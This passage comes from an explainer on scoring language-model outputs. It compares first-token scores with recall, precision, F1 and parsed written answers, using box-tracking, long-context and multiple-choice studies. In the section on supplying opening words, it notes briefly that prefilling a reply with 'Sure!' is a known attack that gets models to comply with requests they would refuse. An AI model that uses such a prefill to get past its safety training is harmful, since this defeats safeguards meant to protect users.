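- Removal from the wrong box: the hat is in Box 3, and the text reads "Remove the hat from Box 0". Box 3 should still contain the hat.
- The same object in two boxes: there is a pill in Box 0, and a jar and a pill in Box 3. Someone removes the pill from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain both its objects.
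- An object removed and put back: someone removes the peach from Box 1 and puts it into Box 0. Box 0 should contain the peach.

In the results below, the failure rate is the share of prompts where the model treats the object as gone from everywhere and leaves it out. The repair rate is the share of those failures where erasing the tag at the best single layer restores the object.

| Test | Model | Recall | Precision | Failure rate | Repair rate |
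|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | CodeLlama-13B | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Removal from the wrong box | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Same object in two boxes | CodeLlama-13B | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Same object in two boxes | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Removed and put back | CodeLlama-13B | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Removed and put back | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

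In these failures, the model leaves out a pill that is still in the box, whereas on the ordinary remove test it names a jar that has gone. Making the tag stronger might keep more removed objects out of the answer, but it would probably also make the model omit more of the pills. Erasing the tag restores many of the pills, but on an ordinary removal it makes the model name the jar again. No single tag strength can work for both cases, because the tag carries no information about which box the object left.

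Removing an object from the wrong box gives the highest failure rates, but it is the least convincing of the tests. A reader who knows that the hat is in Box 3 might assume that "Remove the hat from Box 0" is a mistake and that the speaker meant Box 3. The hat would then be gone, so the answer counted as a failure would be sensible.

The test with two pills has no such ambiguity, and Llama-3.1-70B still fails it on 27% of prompts. Recall can be used to estimate how much the tag explains. If every queried box held two objects, as in the example, and CodeLlama omitted only the pill, in 56% of answers, its recall would be 0.72. Its actual recall is 0.69, so the tag could account for nearly all the missing objects. For Llama, the same calculation gives 0.87, but its actual recall is 0.75, so about half of its omissions must have some other cause.

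When someone puts the removed object back, CodeLlama omits it in 62% of answers, but Llama does so in only 1%. Llama's result goes against the prediction from a global tag, and it may have a mechanism that lets the later operation override the earlier one. Its repair rate of 0.50 on this test comes from at most four failures, too few to interpret. For CodeLlama, erasing the tag repairs only 24% of the failures, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to get the order of the two operations right.

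No first-token figures are given for these tests, but a first-token test would miss some of the omissions, such as the answer "jar" for a box that holds a jar and a pill. If the hat is the only object in the box and the model leaves it out, the test would catch the error, because any other object the model names is wrong.

### Sorting the wrong items by origin

Precision measures how much of an answer is right, but answers with the same precision can be wrong for different reasons. The three answers below are all for the prompt about the jar and the clock. Each has a correct first token, a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

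| Written answer | Origin of the wrong item | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| clock, jar | removed earlier | the removal had too little effect |
| clock, rope | taken from another box | the model picked out the box imprecisely |
| clock, key | never mentioned | the model completed a common phrase |

The rope matters because Box 3 is next to Box 2. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied how models find an item in a list of small groups, which they do partly by the group's position. With 20 groups of three items, position reliably guided Gemma-2-2B at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of its behavior in the middle, where many of the other predictions clustered near the right position. When Tang and colleagues erased the signal for an added object in CodeLlama, a script classified about 80% of the resulting errors as one position away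 from the target. Around 10% came from listing objects from the start of the prompt, and the rest had no clear pattern.

A program can do the sorting, because it generated the prompt and can record what each box holds after every operation. If a named item outside the target set was ever in the queried box, the program labels it as removed earlier. If the item was never in that box but appears somewhere in the prompt, the program labels it as coming from another box. Any other item was never mentioned. The order of these checks matters when objects move between boxes, since a jar moved from Box 2 to Box 3 is a former object of Box 2 and a current object of Box 3. A test with many moves should give such items their own label.

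The counts also need a baseline. The example prompt has one removed object, the jar, and six objects in other boxes, so a model that picked its wrong items at random from the prompt would pick the jar one time in seven. If the jar made up half of the wrong items, that would be a strong sign of trouble with removals.

Some apparent errors may come from the stopping rule. Suppose the model is asked what Box 2 contains and writes "clock. Box 3 contains the rope". A program that collects every object up to the end of the text will record the rope as a wrong answer about Box 2, although the model answered correctly and then went on to Box 3. The evaluator should read some of the raw answers before concluding that the model confuses neighboring boxes.

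Tang and colleagues don't report how many of CodeLlama's wrong items on the remove test were removed objects and how many came from other boxes. Other researchers have sorted errors this way on tasks with a single correct value. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave models a stream of changing values for 46 categories and asked for the latest value of each. Of 9,753 errors from 54 models, 56.1% were earlier values from the right category, 0.7% were values from another category, and 0.2% were values that had never appeared in the stream. In 42.5%, the model produced no value. In a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B, Guo and colleagues found that 331 of 333 wrong answers were old values of the right variable and the other two came from a different variable.

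On such tasks the model gives the old value instead of the current one, so even a first-token score would usually detect the error. When the answer is a list, the model can give the old value after the current one, where a first-token score would not detect it.

Guo and colleagues also applied a strict version of this sorting to the boxes task. They counted an error as old only if the whole answer exactly matched an earlier state of the box, and 25.9% of the errors met that standard. This rule misses some over-retrieval, such as the answer "clock, jar, rope", which includes the removed jar but matches no earlier state. It also counts some omissions as old errors. If someone adds a watch to a box that holds a peach, the answer "peach" matches the earlier state, even though the error is leaving out the watch. Sorting item by item avoids both problems.

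Where wrong answers come from can change as a task gets harder. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that with few updates, wrong answers tend to be the values just before the current one. As updates accumulate, the errors spread to much older values, and then a growing share are values that never appeared in the text. An evaluator should therefore report the origins of wrong answers separately for each number of operations, since a single average would combine prompts where the model's answer is slightly out of date with prompts where it fails to track the value at all.

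Newer models can also make tracking errors when the history is long enough. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, and asked what one slot contained at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Claude's responses hit the length limit. Given only the final contents of the slots, both models answered all 40 correctly.

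## Long contexts: copying too much and saying too little

Answers on the boxes task are a few words long, but newer models often read tens of thousands of tokens and then write pages of reasoning or answer text. A first-token score is almost useless for such outputs because it covers only the first token of a long text. Recall and precision still work, and they show the same two errors on a larger scale, with models either copying too much of what they read or leaving too much out.

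### Copying the prompt into the reasoning

In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used GSM-Infinite, which hides an arithmetic problem requiring 10 to 20 operations in a long text full of irrelevant numbers. A program generates the text, so the researchers know exactly which sentences matter.

They measured copying by sliding a window of n tokens along the reasoning and counting how often the tokens in the window also appear together in the prompt. For reasoning of m tokens y₁ … y_m,

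overlap = 1/(m − n + 1) × Σᵢ 1[yᵢ … yᵢ₊ₙ₋₁ appears in the prompt]

where the sum runs over every position of the window. Three tokens in a row can match by accident, but ten in a row usually mean that the model copied them. The result is a share of the reasoning, not of the prompt, so a model that repeats one sentence from the prompt a hundred times also gets a high overlap.

All seven models copied more as the prompt grew. Between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, the three-token overlap rose from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus, and from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, which copied least.

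For DeepSeek-V3.2 at 64,000 tokens, accuracy collapsed once the ten-token overlap passed 0.4. The totals below are sums of the counts Fang and colleagues give for each difficulty level.

| Ten-token overlap | Attempts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 208 | 55% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 721 | 64% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 105 | 11% |
| 0.6 and above | 16 | 0% |

Heavy copying nearly always went with failure, but it was rare. Only 121 of the 1,050 attempts had an overlap of 0.4 or more, and 109 of those were wrong. That is a little under a quarter of the 461 wrong answers, so DeepSeek made most of its mistakes while copying less.

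Copying also uses up tokens. DeepSeek's reasoning ran to about 21,000 tokens at low overlap and more than 58,000 at the highest. Two smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, hit their token limit on most high-overlap attempts and got nothing right at the highest overlaps. Claude Opus 4.5's overlap stayed below 0.2 on 94% of attempts, and its reasoning didn't get longer when it copied more. Its accuracy still fell as overlap rose, so running out of tokens can't fully explain why errors rise with copying.

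These are correlations, and hard problems might cause both the copying and the errors. Fang and colleagues therefore compared problems with the same number of operations. On ten-operation problems, DeepSeek was right 69% of the time when the overlap was 0.2 to 0.4, and 6% of the time when it was 0.4 to 0.6. This makes problem difficult a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because problems with the same number of operations can differ in other ways. A model may also copy because its reasoning has already gone wrong. Reasoning that led to a correct answer overlapped more with the relevant sentences and less with the rest.

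### Rewarding the right copying

A training experiment gets closer to cause and effect. Fang and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models by reinforcement learning, in which a model's outputs earn a numerical reward and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. They used

reward = correct answer (1 or 0) + 0.1 × overlap with relevant text − 0.3 × overlap with irrelevant text

and compared it with versions that left out one or both of the overlap terms. The table gives Qwen3.5-9B's average scores on long-context benchmarks that were not part of its training.

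| Reward | Up to 32,000 tokens | Up to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 78.5 | 70.2 |
| … plus bonus for relevant copying | 73.4 | 61.9 |
| … plus penalty for irrelevant copying | 72.0 | – |
| … plus both | 81.3 | 74.8 |

The bonus alone made the model worse. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the bonus encouraging copying in general, since a model that copies everything also copies the relevant text. On one retrieval benchmark, the bonus doubled the length of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's reasoning, from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens. Adding the penalty reduced the length to 2,066 tokens and the three-token overlap from 36.6% to 27.0%.

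The experiment shows that the combined reward improves accuracy, but not that copying caused DeepSeek's errors, because the reward changed what the models copied, how much they copied and how long they reasoned all at once. Copying less doesn't guarantee success either. In one example, a model trained only on correct answers copied nothing from a list of words it had to count, then repeated a single word until it ran out of tokens.

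### Why recall alone rewards over-retrieval

Recall also rewards relevant text without penalizing irrelevant text. The target set is fixed, so naming one more item can raise recall but never lower it. The surest way for a model to get high recall is to name everything in the context.

O'Hare (2026), in *The Copy Ceiling*, calculated what that strategy would score. O'Hare's system looks up each question in a collection of 8,146 concepts and adds an extract of up to 1,500 tokens to the prompt. Ten models answered 510 questions about how the concepts relate, and a program checked whether the right names appeared in the answers. Average recall was 0.265 without the extract and between 0.897 and 0.942 with it, depending on the model. O'Hare then scored the extract as if it were an answer, and its recall was 0.964, higher than any model's.

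O'Hare rejects the copy as an answer because it lacks precision, conciseness and relevance. Recall measures none of these qualities, so the program would also give full marks to a list too broad to use. O'Hare did not measure the precision of whole answers, so nobody knows how much the ten models over-listed. The extracts are also short, but the argument applies to long prompts too, because a copy of a 64,000-token prompt would include every target item in it.

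The copy's score is still a useful baseline because it separates the target names the model left out from those it never received. Across all ten models, the answers omitted 735 target names that were in the extract and 757 that were not. When O'Hare used a model to rephrase the questions without the concepts' titles, the copy's recall fell to 0.328, so low recall on those questions would be mostly due to the lookup.

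The extract also made the models say less about what it didn't cover. For each of the ten models, 76 target names were missing from the extracts, making 760 in total. The models named 92 of these without the extract and three with it. A second model judged 71 of the 92 to be real answers and none of the three, so loose matching alone doesn't explain the drop.

### Why precision alone rewards silence

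Precision has the opposite weakness. A model can keep it high by outputting only the items most likely to be right, and an answer with one correct item and nothing else scores 1. An empty answer has a precision of 0/0, and if the evaluator skips such answers, they don't lower the model's score.

Detecting omissions requires a complete list of what belongs in the answer, which rarely exists for open-ended writing. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) built such lists for Formula 1 racing. Models received timing data and explained a decision, such as when a driver stopped for new tires. A program used the same data to list the facts each explanation should cover, including the laps of the stops, the tire changes and the finishing position. A language model then extracted the claims from each explanation so the program could check them.

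In Portuguese, xAI's grok-4.3 had the highest precision of six leading models and the lowest recall. The data supported 89% of its claims, but it covered only 46% of the facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision, 82%, but by far the highest recall, 84%. As a result, Claude ranks first by F1 and Grok last.

Grok made more claims in English, about nine per answer instead of four, with almost the same precision. It also had the highest recall and F1 of the six models. The English comparison is less reliable, though, because a content filter blocked about a third of Grok's prompts.

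Santillana tested a possible remedy in English, asking five of the models for every fact the data could support. Mean recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Most of the fall came from Grok, which dropped from 0.84 to 0.27; the average of the other four changed little, from 0.55 to 0.52. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini each improved by about ten points. Santillana describes the answers as more verbose and less precise, but precision stayed level or rose for all five models.

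Grok's drop may be partly a scoring error. Santillana warns that when the claim extractor fails, the software can silently record zero coverage, and that this temporarily reversed a ranking during the study. A failed extraction lowers recall but can leave precision unchanged, which matches Grok's scores. The experiment is good evidence that asking for completeness doesn't reliably help, but only weak evidence that it usually makes answers less complete.

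Models also omit a lot when the input is much longer. Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026), in *Gavel*, had 12 models summarize court cases of 32,000 to 512,000 tokens and used a checklist of 26 kinds of information to compare the results with experts' summaries. For ten of the models, precision was at least ten points higher than recall. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3%, although its prompt defined every item on the checklist. When models instead extracted the items from one chunk of the documents at a time, recall was on average 28 points higher than in the leading models' summaries, so models could find much of the information that the summaries left out.

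### Reading recall and precision together

The table gives one real case of each combination. The annual-report figures come from *LEDGER* (2026), a benchmark for finding financial data in long company reports. The second row shows the remove test from the boxes task.

| Case | Recall | Precision | F1 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, figures in annual reports | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 | few errors of either kind |
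| CodeLlama-13B, after a removal | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.65 | lists too much |
| GPT-5.5, race decisions in English | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.65 | says too little |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, summaries of whole races | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 | misses facts and adds unsupported ones |

Recall and precision can both be high even when no answer is fully correct. If every answer should contain ten items, and each has nine of them plus one wrong item, both scores are 0.9 and exact match is zero.

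When recall is high and precision is low, the evaluator should check both the source of the extra items and the prompt's instructions. *Padding to k* (2026) reports that open-weight models pad their lists when the output format requires a minimum number of entries. In one example, the format required five entries but only two were correct. Gemma 4 31B gave both and added "management experience", "communication skills" and "collaboration skills".

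Low recall with high precision usually means that the model left items out. Before blaming the model, the evaluator should check that the missing items were in the context, that the answer wasn't cut off, and that the scoring software read all of it.

If both are low, the model may be replacing right items with wrong ones, or it may list too much on some examples and too little on others. You can tell which only from the scores for individual answers. How the model is asked for information can also matter. On LEDGER, a Ministral model found 87.9% of figures when asked for one at a time. When it had to extract a full set in a fixed structure, its recall was 41.4% and it invented many entries.

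F1 doesn't show the direction of the error, because swapping the values of recall and precision leaves it unchanged, as the box example in the first section showed. CodeLlama and GPT-5.5 both have an F1 of 0.65 in the table, but CodeLlama names too many things and GPT-5.5 names too few. A rise in F1 also doesn't show which error shrank.

A system with a middling F1 can score lower than one that simply names every candidate. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) describes three very different results that all have an F1 of 0.45, on data where about a third of the candidates are correct. Naming every candidate there would give a recall of 1, a precision of about 0.33 and an F1 of about 0.50.

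F1 can also reward hedging. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a model asked who won the 1994 World Cup might answer "Brazil and Italy". One of the two is right, so the F1 is 0.67. If the model gives Brazil a 60% chance and Italy a 40% chance, naming only Brazil has an expected F1 of 0.60, so naming both scores higher on average. Under exact match, the hedged answer always scores zero. Gupta and colleagues avoid the problem by marking a double answer wrong when the question has a single answer. On questions that call for a list, an extra guess still raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current expected F1. If the current expected F1 is 0.8, adding a guess with a 45% chance of being right raises it, even though the guess is more likely to be wrong than right.

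## Multiple-choice questions: the first token and the written choice

A multiple-choice question has no list to complete. The answer is one option, usually marked with a letter, so a single token can be the whole answer. Evaluators have long used this to save work. They end the prompt with "Answer:", compare the logits of A, B, C and D at the next position, and take the highest as the model's choice:

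choice = the letter a in {A, B, C, D} with the highest p(a | x)

This takes one forward pass per question and doesn't require working out which option a written reply favors. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) still uses the method because parsing free text is sensitive to formatting, capitalization and wordiness.

Cloze scoring, a related method, compares the probabilities of the options' full texts. The model never sees the options side by side, so their order can't affect the result, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out. But every extra token lowers an option's total probability, so raw totals can favor short options, according to *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026).

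The four-letter shortcut compares only the scores of the answer letters, while first-token accuracy takes the highest-scoring token in the model's whole vocabulary. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) reports both on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.1% when only the letters were compared, but 6.4% when the right letter had to outscore every other token. Its top token was a valid letter, right or wrong, on only 9.5% of the questions. Papers may call either measure a first-token score.

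### How an unlikely letter becomes the answer

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an opinion survey. The question is how much the model worries about being the victim of a terrorist attack, and the options are A (a little), B (not at all), C (a lot) and D (refused). The probabilities below are invented to show how the method goes wrong.

| Next token | Probability |
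|---|---|
| Sure | 0.950 |
| I | 0.030 |
| C | 0.004 |
| A | 0.003 |
| B | 0.001 |
| D | 0.001 |

The shortcut records C, which gets 44% if the evaluator rescales the four letters' probabilities to add up to 1. But the model's full response starts with "Sure!" and then answers A. C was the most likely of the four letters, but the model was very unlikely to start with any of them.

First-token scoring also records an answer when the model refuses. A reply that starts with "I cannot" contains no choice, but one of the four letters still has a higher logit than the other three, so the evaluator counts it as the model's answer. When a model reasons before it answers, first-token scoring uses the logits from before it has generated any reasoning.

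Checking that the top token is a letter catches most of these cases, but not all. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is a valid letter but is used as an English article.

### The mismatch in 2024

Wang and colleagues measured how often the shortcut and the written reply gave different choices. They tested six instruction-tuned models (trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations): Llama-2-Chat in three sizes, two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. They used 414 questions on public issues from American opinion surveys and asked each with the options in ten different orders. To read the replies, they trained a classifier on hand-labeled examples. It was 99% accurate on test replies, compared with 55% for simple string matching.

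The mismatch reached 66.2% for Llama-2-7B-Chat but was 13.3% for the 70B version, and the Mistral models generally had lower mismatch than the Llama models. Telling the model to start its answer with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six models but didn't remove it.

When the prompt included a dummy example ending in "Answer: C" to show the expected format, Llama-2-70B-Chat's top letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the plain instruction to start with a letter. The model's written choices were spread more evenly.

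Refusals account for part of the mismatch. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused up to 51.4% of the survey questions, either by choosing the "Refused" option or by declining to answer, while the 70B version refused fewer than 10%. The smaller model also refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written-answer score there was zero, lower than its first-token score. In such a case, the first-token score might be appropriate for a claim about the model's knowledge, but a person who asked the model those questions would get no answers.

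Across all of MMLU, the written answers usually scored higher. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by five of the same researchers, added Google's Gemma-7B-Instruct. The prompt asked for a single letter.

| Model | First-token score on MMLU | Written-answer score on MMLU | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 30.2 | 50.8 | 56.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34.9 | 43.1 | 51.4% |
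| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 40.2 | 47.6 | 35.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 10.2% |

Gemma's 30.2% is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but it understates what the model knew. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so its letter came as the third token. Taking the letter scores at that token made its choices slightly more stable when the questions were altered, but still less stable than its written answers.

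The difference in accuracy can hide most of the disagreement between the two methods. Mistral's two scores are 0.4 points apart, but the methods recorded different choices on one question in ten. The questions that only the shortcut got right nearly cancel out those that only the written answer got right. To judge whether the shortcut is a good substitute, an evaluator should therefore compare the choices question by question.

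More recent models also show large gaps, and not always in the same direction. On a set of cybersecurity questions in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by token probabilities and 85.9% by written answer, while Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by probabilities and 45.7% by written answer. Gemma-4 therefore leads by about 27 points under the first method, and Qwen3.6 leads by about 40 under the second. A written score as low as Gemma-4's can result from problems in the replies or from errors in the program that extracts answers from them.

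### The space before the letter

Some of the error comes from looking up the wrong version of the letter. Many models have separate tokens for "D" and "D" with a leading space. If the prompt ends in "Answer:", the natural continuation is the token that includes the space. If the prompt already ends in a space, the evaluator has to look up the bare letter. Published work uses both conventions.

*Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) compared the bare letter with the space and letter joined in one token on 15 models. The joined token raised every model's MMLU score, by between 0.1 and 2.5 points. The largest gain on any test was just over 11 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage. Even the small gains on MMLU changed the ranking. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led by 82.3 to 81.9 with the bare letter, while Qwen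 2.5 72B led by 83.2 to 82.6 with the joined token.

This takes no extra work, so an evaluator who uses letter scores has little reason not to do it. But it only changes which letter token the evaluator looks up, so it can't help when the model would start its answer with "Sure" instead of a letter. The gain also shrank to a statistically insignificant half a point when Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before giving its letter.

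### Supplying the opening words

Cappelletti and colleagues tried to make the answer letter come first. They started the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", had the model continue from there, and compared the letters at the next position. This technique, called prefilling, comes from attacks on safety training, in which an opening such as "Sure!" can lead a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

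Prefilling raised the average four-letter score of all eight models across 14 benchmarks, by between 1.8 points (Ministral-8B) and 25.9 points (Gemma-2-9B). With prefilling, Llama-3.1-8B's top token on MMLU was a valid letter on 99.3% of questions, up from 9.5%, and its accuracy over the whole vocabulary rose from 6.4% to 64.0%.

The largest gains from prefilling partly reflect a poor starting point. Prefilling raised Gemma-2-9B's MMLU score from 33.9% to 72.1%, but adding an instruction to answer only with one of the options raised it to 70.2% without prefilling. For other models, the instruction did little or lowered the scores, so prefilling was more dependable.

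Prefilling doesn't always work. It lowered Gemma-7B's score on a test of moral decisions from 77.5% to 64.3%. Even after prefilling, Phi-4's top token was a valid letter on only 41.2% of MMLU questions, although it scored 79.7% when only the four answer letters were compared. An evaluator who saw only that score wouldn't know that the model was usually about to write something else.

Prefilling also changes what the evaluator measures, because the model has to choose an option immediately, without reasoning, and has little chance to refuse. If Llama-2-7B-Chat picked letters for the moral scenarios with a prefill, its score would show which options it favored when made to choose, but a user asking the same questions without the prefill would still get a refusal.

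### Reading the choice from the reply

Letting the model write freely avoids these problems, but a person or program must then find the choice in the text. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had people read 1,000 replies from eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and record which option each reply chose, if any. They then measured how well automatic methods agreed with these readers, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. On the scale below, 100 is perfect agreement.

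| Method | No set format | Reasoning first | Set format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring letter | 74.7 | – | 94.1 |
| Text patterns such as "The answer is" | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 |
| xFinder-Llama, a model trained to extract answers | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Other human readers | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 |

Asking for a set format, such as "Answer: C", brings the letter scores much closer to the human readings. It also stops the model from working through the problem, which can lower its score. In science and mathematics subjects, the models averaged 47.2% when they reasoned first and 43.6% with the set format, by xFinder's readings.

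Text patterns fail mostly by missing answers. When the models reasoned first, the patterns found no choice in 8.2% of replies on a corrected version of MMLU, and each counted as an error. Using xFinder instead raised average accuracy there from 57.6% to 60.3%.

An extraction model has the opposite weakness of finding an answer where there isn't one. One reply contained an argument that most Venus figurines come from Europe but ended with "Answer: B. Africa". The human readers marked such replies as having no valid answer. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies with this kind of contradiction and another 1,000 that endorsed several options. The better version of xFinder flagged 1.9% of the contradictory replies and 10.9% of those with multiple answers. When replies were deliberately ambiguous, it sometimes appeared to solve the question itself instead of reporting that no option had been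 chosen.

*QVAC Genesis III* (2026) lets its extraction model return "no answer" or "multiple answers", and reports the share of replies with a single clear choice. Readers can therefore see how often replies lack a clear choice, but the figure reflects only the failures that the extraction model recognizes.

Extraction errors can be as large as any gap between letter scores and written answers. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, saved one set of Qwen3-8B's answers to GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, and applied three extraction rules to the same text. Accuracy was 54.6% under a loose rule, which often picked up numbers from the middle of the working, and 90.4% under a rule that took the last number in the reply. Evaluators should therefore check their rule against a sample of replies that people have read, and allow enough tokens for the answer to appear.

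### What the opening of a reasoned reply reveals

Most current models reason before they answer, so their first token is usually a word like "First", "Let" or "To". Kim and No (2026) tested how much this word matters in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*. For each problem, they ranked the possible opening words by probability, skipping any markers that come before the text. They then made the model start with a word of a given rank and continue as usual. The results below are for GSM8K.

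| Model | Probability of top opening | Correct after top opening | Correct after 20th-ranked opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B, instruction-tuned | 0.995 | 96.66% | 96.63% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.974 | 96.39% | 90.13% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.773 | 92.48% | 90.25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.653 | 87.69% | 85.41% |

Gemma's most likely first token was about three million times as likely as its 20th-ranked token, but the model answered correctly just as often after either one. Among the instruction-tuned models, accuracy fell most for Qwen3.6-27B, but nine out of ten of its answers were still correct.

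The chain rule from the first section explains why a probability of 0.995 can say so little about the answer. Writing w for the opening word, the chance of a correct reply to a prompt x is

P(correct | x) = Σ p(w | x) × P(correct | x, w)

where the sum runs over all possible openings. The shortcut uses only the first factor, p(w | x). If the second factor is nearly the same for every w, the model can be almost certain how to begin, and that certainty carries no information about whether it will be right. In Gemma's case, the 0.995 measures a habit of phrasing.

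The opening does affect what follows. Kim and No removed the first word from the replies and found that the remaining text still varied more when the openings varied. They then used reinforcement learning in which a model's attempts at each problem were spread over different openings. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on four harder mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% with ordinary training to 43.8% with this method. Different openings led to different routes, many of which reached the right answer.

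The experiment used mathematics problems with numerical answers, so it is only indirect evidence about multiple choice. The figures are also averages, so they don't show whether changing the opening fixed some problems and spoiled others. The result can't apply to single-letter replies, because forcing a different letter changes the answer itself.

Letter probabilities can still be useful for a model that reasons, provided the evaluator measures them after the reasoning. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) uses the probability of the final answer letter, which depends on the reasoning the model has already written.

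### When the letters are enough

Letter scoring was designed for models that didn't converse. Wang and colleagues note in *Look at the Text* that a base model, which is trained only to continue text, often follows instructions too poorly for its written answer to be interpretable. Its prompt usually contains a few solved questions that each end in "Answer:" and a letter, so another letter is the natural next token. The opening also seems to matter more for base models. When Kim and No tested the base version of Gemma4-31B, accuracy fell from 70.0% after the top opening to 55.3% after the 20th.

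The format matters more than the type of model. Verma scored Qwen3-14B in four ways on 1,000 MMLU questions:

| Prompt and scoring method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chat format, written answer, no examples | 77.2% |
| Chat format, written answer, five examples | 75.2% |
| Plain text, letter scores, five examples | 75.8% |
| Chat format, letter scores at the start of the reply | 21.1% |

Letter scores worked well with the plain prompt but fell below chance with the chat format. The same mistake lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6, so no standard correction can fix a score taken this way. The order of worked examples can also affect the score. When Verma reordered the same five examples for Qwen3-8B, its MMLU score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

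Before running a full test, an evaluator can check whether the prompt format suits first-token scoring by measuring how often the top token in the whole vocabulary is an answer letter. When it is, first-token scoring picks that letter and greedy decoding writes it, so the recorded and written choices can differ only if the letter was the article "A" or the model changes its answer later in the reply. The mismatch rate can't exceed the share of questions where the top token isn't a letter plus the share where it is a letter but not the model's final choice. In Cappelletti and colleagues' test, Qwen-2-7B's top token was a letter on 85.9% of MMLU questions, so the remaining questions could add at most about 14 percentage points to the mismatch rate.

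Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, propose adding up the probabilities of all the permitted answers at the scored position. They treat a median total below 0.5 as a warning. Their prompts quoted a multiple-choice question and asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would get it right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Qwen3-4B tended to answer the quoted question first. In one case it gave the letter A a probability of almost exactly 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about five trillionths. Comparing only the numbers' probabilities still produced a forecast, but across three Qwen3 models these forecasts were no better than chance at separating the questions a reader got right from those it got wrong.

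The comparison can be useful even when the total is low. In another of Guo and colleagues' tests, the Qwen3 models typically gave "True" and "False" a combined probability of less than one in ten million, but comparing just those two words still ranked a correct trivia answer above an incorrect one 86% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B similarly scored 63.1% on MMLU from letters that were rarely its top token. So a low total is a reason to read some of the replies and compare them with the recorded choices, which shows whether the letter scores are usable.

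Many commercial providers don't release the probabilities, so none of this is possible for their models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) therefore ranks the options by probability for open models and has closed models write their answers. The two methods give scores 20 to 40 points apart on some models, so a gap between an open and a closed model scored this way could come entirely from the difference in method.

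## Factual questions: repairing the first token leaves most answers wrong

The answer to an open factual question is often a name several tokens long, whereas a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested how much correcting the first token helps. They took questions that models got wrong at the first token, changed the model's final internal state to favor the correct token, and let the model write the rest. The first token was then usually right, but the full answer was usually still wrong.

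### How the edit works

Eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each answered 500 questions from PopQA, a factual dataset that lists the accepted answers to each question. Every prompt began with three worked examples. The target token was the first token of the first accepted answer. A question counted as a failure if any other token containing a letter or digit had a higher logit than the target.

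A model computes each logit from its final state h, a long list of numbers, and a fixed list w of the same length for each token:

logit = h · w = (h · u) × ‖w‖

Here u is the direction of w, ‖w‖ is its length, and h · u is the support that the state gives to the token. Ruscio and Thompson found the median support T that the target token had when the model answered correctly. For each failure, they then replaced h with

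h′ = h + (T − h · u) u

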